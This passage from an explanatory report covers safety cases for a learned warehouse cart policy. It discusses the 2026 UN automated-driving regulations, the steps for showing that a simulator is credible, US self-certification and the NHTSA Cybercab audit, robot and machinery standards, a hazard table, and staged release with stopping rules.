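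A guarantee can also cover the wrong quantity. For example, conformal calibration of a monitor supports a claim about delays caused by false alarms, but not a claim about injuries.

Kim and colleagues also separate evidence by whether it describes the plan, the trajectory or the running machine. For the tall load on the ramp, checking every possible route before the cart moves gives plan-level evidence, which does not cover sensor errors or a policy that leaves its route. Counting completed errands in which a tall load entered the ramp gives trajectory-level evidence, but the company could not tell from that count when the danger began or whether an intervention came in time. Evidence from the running machine, such as the timing of an alarm, is closest to physical safety but often specific to one robot and its sensors. The company needs all three for this hazard, because any one of the plan,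 the driving and the alarm could fail while the other two worked.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules are set out in two parallel texts, numbered in a later amendment request on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement based on *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

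The table combines UN News' summary of the adopted rules with details of the January draft. Those details come from *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety through development, production, deployment and later operation, with internal and external audits |
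| Operating domain | Describe the places, roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic in which the system will drive |
| Safety case | Show through claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads |
| Credibility of tests | Show that each test environment, including the simulator, is good enough for its purpose |
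| Monitoring in service | Watch the vehicles in use, investigate and report serious events, and update the hazard analysis |
| Data storage | Record safety-relevant data that others can retrieve in standard formats |

The draft requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley points out that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. In a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said this was deliberate and explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail test methods.

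A single pass mark would be hard to set for vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a city taxi. Without one, the outcome depends heavily on how strictly the assessor judges the safety case. Assessors could easily disagree about the Santa Monica collision, for example, because a careful driver might have braked no better than Waymo's car but approached the school more slowly.

The rules do not require or exclude any particular technology, so a manufacturer may use a learned driving policy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's agenda for December 2026 includes *end-to-end systems*, which use one learned model for most of the path from sensors to driving commands.

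### Dates of effect and who is bound

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News had reported that it would take effect about a month after the vote. It will bind every party that has neither objected nor declared that it will not apply the rules from that date. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

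The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should begin its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and should explain in writing if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into law. China's representative said her country was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

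Neither text covers a cart that stays inside a warehouse. The company could still use them as a model, especially for its simulator.

### Steps for showing that a simulation is credible

rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists what manufacturers had to document under the draft. rFpro sells simulation software and so benefits from the requirement, but its list agrees with the other accounts of the text. The cart's simulator illustrates each step.

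1. **Scope.** The engineers describe the simulator and what they will use it for. They might use it to compare routes and braking distances, but exclude injuries.
2. **Limitations and assumptions.** They record what the simulator leaves out, such as soft loads that shift or people who freeze.
3. **Sources of uncertainty.** They estimate how far each uncertain input could move the result. If the real brakes deliver between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared, the braking distance from top speed lies between 0.8 and 1.33 metres, before any delay.
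4. **Numerical error.** They check how much of the result comes from the computation itself. A simple program that updates the cart's motion every 20 milliseconds gives a braking distance of 1.02 metres where the exact answer is 1 metre. With updates every 10 milliseconds it gives 1.01 metres. The change between the two runs reveals the size of the remaining error even when nobody has the exact answer.
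5. **Comparison with real tests.** They explain every discrepancy. If the simulated cart stops in 0.5 metres and the real one in 1.4, they might trace 0.4 metres to the delay and 0.5 to weaker brakes.
6. **Traceability.** They link each simulated result in the safety case to the simulator and the real tests that support its use.

The fifth step requires an explanation because a correction factor can hide the cause of the error. Multiplying the simulated distance by 2.8 gives the right answer at 2 metres per second, but at 1 metre per second it gives 35 centimetres when the real cart needs 45.

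Two weeks before the vote, an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed that manufacturers separately document the scope and limitations of each simulation *toolchain*, the set of programs and models that together produce a simulated result. This is consistent with the evidence from robot arms, where one simulator predicted task success well but not safety violations. The company should therefore validate its simulator separately for each simulated quantity it wants to use.

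Assessors can then test the manufacturer's conclusions. Sidley reports that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. A proposed explanation of the rules, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would allow these confirmatory tests to be virtual if they stay within what the toolchain can do. Virtual tests are cheap, but they cannot expose an error they share with the manufacturer's tests, such as simulated brakes that are too strong.

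Parts of this approach are older than the UN rules. One part of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the credibility of virtual toolchains, and another covers reporting by manufacturers once vehicles are in service.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves a vehicle before sale. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, so that manufacturers can test whether a vehicle complies. When Sidley published its analysis in March 2026, no federal regulation covered automated driving itself.

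Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, shows what this certification covers. The vehicle has no permanently attached manual controls such as a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far the certification rests on Tesla's decision that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

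NHTSA's description includes "related issues" but does not mention how Tesla trained the driving policy or tested it in simulation, or how often the policy fails. A Cybercab could therefore do well on every question the agency lists and still drive badly. NHTSA can investigate bad driving as a safety defect, as it did with Waymo, but that inquiry began after Waymo's cars had passed school buses on public roads.

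Missing controls are also an issue under the UN system, because many older vehicle rules were written for vehicles with a human driver. In June, the forum amended about 90 of its existing regulations so that they also work for vehicles without conventional controls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of the agency's standards apply to such designs. The audit query will show how the agency judges Tesla's own answers about how the standards apply.

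The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members build most vehicles sold in the United States, supported adoption of the UN text. But it objected that a mandatory safety case regulates a company's internal processes, while American standards traditionally regulate vehicle performance.

### Standards and law for robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition, from 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. It sets requirements for functions that protect people, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force. Kim and colleagues list it among the standards that govern physical safety and note that researchers usually study such protection separately from planning and learning. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, is a closer fit for a warehouse cart.

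Two-legged robots do not fit well into standards that treat a loss of power as safe, because they fall over without power. ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It is expected in 2028, so for several product generations humanoid makers will have to base their safety cases on standards written for other machines.

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, compile a technical file and declare conformity, for most machines without an outside body. These duties also apply to a company that builds a cart for its own use. A new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network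 whose training has ended.

These rules don't clearly cover a learned policy. If separate, conventional components keep the cart's speed and distance within safe limits, the policy counts as ordinary control software, and nobody has to examine the demonstrations or simulator used to develop it. If the company relies on a learned monitor to prevent injuries, the monitor performs a safety function and may need an outside assessment from 2027.

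This gives companies a good reason to keep learned components out of their safety functions. However, a learned policy can cause harm without breaking a speed or distance limit, for example by taking a tall load down a ramp. The manufacturer's general duty to assess risks covers that hazard but does not specify how much evidence about the policy is enough.

### A compact case for the cart

The company could start with six hazards. Each row of the table needs a fuller argument, but even this short version shows where a difference between simulation and reality would invalidate the safety case.

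| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Assumption that the sim-to-real gap could break | Check on the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out at a blind corner | The cart stops before contact | A 0.5 m/s limit and a worst-case calculation of 1.6 m | The brakes reach 1.5 m/s² within 0.3 seconds | 300 stops with different loads and floors |
| The cart touches someone while overtaking | The contact is too gentle to injure | A speed cap, a padded bumper and official contact limits | A real impact is no harder than a simulated one | Impacts on an instrumented dummy with the heaviest load |
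| The camera misses a person | The laser scanner stops the cart anyway | Dummy crossings with the camera switched off | Real clothes and plastic reflect the laser as they do in simulation | Crossings with dark clothes and a half-hidden dummy |
| A tall load tips on the ramp | No load above 1.2 m enters the ramp | A check of all 2,000 possible deliveries | The cart has the load's true height, as it does in simulation | Hand measurements of a sample of loads |
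| The cart blocks a fire exit | It never stops there | Tests of the backup program that drives it clear | The cart's estimate of its position is accurate | Regular comparison with surveyed marks on the floor |
| The policy swerves until the load falls on someone | The monitor stops the cart in time | Timely alarms in 59 failures by the installed policy | The monitor's scores have not shifted since calibration | Investigation of any change in the false-alarm rate, including a fall |

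None of the claims rests on a simulated injury rate or on results from other machines. The 240 filtered runs of a robot arm without a collision are a good reason to give the cart a filter, but they don't show that this cart's filter works.

The claims in the blind-corner, laser-scanner and monitor rows are also not independent, because they all rely on the same brakes. If the brakes wear, all three claims fail together, so the company cannot count the monitor as a separate backup for the speed limit.

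Adding up the hazards makes the safety case more demanding. If each of the six hazards is allowed to cause one injury a year, the cart is allowed to cause six. To keep the total at one a year, each hazard can be allowed only one injury every six years. At blind corners, that raises the number of clean encounters needed from about 1,100 to 6,600.

Each 95% confidence bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so across six hazards the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. To hold that total at 5%, the engineers would replace the 3 in the formula n = 3 · e · T with −ln(0.05/6), or about 4.8. The blind corner would then need about 10,500 clean encounters, or 350 hours of staged crossings at two minutes each. The company would do better to base this claim on the worst-case calculation and use fewer crossings to look for errors in the calculation's assumptions.

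### A staged release

The company can collect evidence from the cheaper tests first, to find problems before it exposes people to the cart. The engineers should set each number below before starting the stage it applies to.

| Stage | What the cart does | Condition for moving on | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5,400 segment cases and 2,000 deliveries | No enforced limit is broken | Any breach of an enforced limit |
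| Empty hall | 300 braking tests and 400 dummy crossings | Stops stay within the worst case and near misses match the prediction | One stop beyond the worst case, one contact, or more than 29 near misses where the simulator predicts 20 |
| Supervised work | 3,000 errands at up to 0.5 m/s, with an attendant who can brake | The attendant never has to prevent a contact | One contact or one necessary intervention |
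| Limited service | Normal errands in one area with trained staff, still at low speed near people | A full review of the case before each extension | Any injury, six passes within 20 centimetres in one week, or a change in the policy, sensors, floor or staff |

The speed limit in the third stage gives the attendant time to act. If the attendant takes 1.5 seconds to react, the cart travels about 0.9 metres before stopping from 0.5 metres per second, but 4.4 metres from top speed. The cart would complete about 250 errands a day at the lower speed, so the stage would take 12 working days.

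This stage stops if the attendant has to step in even once, which is strict but practical. If the cart would hurt someone on one errand in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that the attendant would have to step in at least once. At the target of one in 10,000, the chance of a stop is still 26%. The engineers would then check the recording to see whether the cart would have braked by itself. Passing this stage does not show that the cart meets the target, so the safety case still depends on the constraints.

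For the last stage, suppose the earlier tests predict an average of two passes within 20 centimetres a week, and a rule stops the cart if there are six or more in a week. If the prediction is right, chance alone would trigger the rule about once a year. If the true average were six a week, the rule would stop the cart within about two weeks on average.

After a stop, the company returns to the stage whose evidence has failed. It retests the cart in the empty hall after a brake fault, and it tests a new policy in simulation first. Under this rule, Waymo's August 2025 software release would have required a return to earlier tests, but they would have caught the school-bus fault only if the safety case covered stopped school buses.

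### Objections and replies

The company that writes the case also wants to release the cart. It can choose favourable tests, word its claims to be easy to meet and leave out an awkward hazard. An assessor may then find a long document convincing mainly because it looks thorough.

Fixing the stopping rules in advance prevents some of this, since the company can't reinterpret a bad result afterwards. An outside reviewer can also look for gaps in the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors be able to name situations a manufacturer hasn't tested and request evidence on them. The company could also pay a second team for every false assumption the team finds. These measures make a misleading case harder to write, but they don't reveal hazards that neither the company nor its reviewers have thought of. Monitoring in service may reveal such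 hazards, though possibly only after someone gets hurt.

Assessors may also lack the data and standards they need to reject a weak case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that nobody can currently measure the level of a competent and careful driver, that the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, and that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to judge complex situations. It also calls the simulation rules too prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance is an industry group with an interest in lighter rules, but its complaints don't contradict each other, since the draft specifies the paperwork in detail and leaves the amount of testing open.

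The guidance may not close that gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal for manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose for testing the fallback response. But the proposal removes references to statistical methods for setting the sample size, so an assessor could accept ten tests without a failure as sufficient, although the true failure rate could still be 26%. The guidance also won't be ready when Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, about two months later.

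The data-storage and reporting duties partly address this by giving authorities records from the vehicles themselves to compare with the claims in the safety case. Researchers and the public may still see little, as the redactions in Waymo's filings show. For the cart, the company could give its workers' safety representatives the near-miss logs and the power to apply the stopping rules.

Cost is a more serious problem for small laboratories. A full management system with outside audits could cost more than the research. The Alliance makes a similar point when it asks for validation duties that match the risk. A laboratory can reduce the cost by claiming less. If it reports only a simulated result, as Jacobson and Xue do, it needs to state what the simulator leaves out. If it runs a light robot behind a fence, it can replace most of the cart's table with evidence that the fence holds and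 that the robot stops when someone opens the gate.

A small team can also test the basic assumptions about the cart, because the 300 braking tests and 400 dummy crossings take about 23 hours at two minutes each. A laboratory that cannot run these tests can still publish its policy, but anyone who uses that policy on a loaded cart among people will have to run them.
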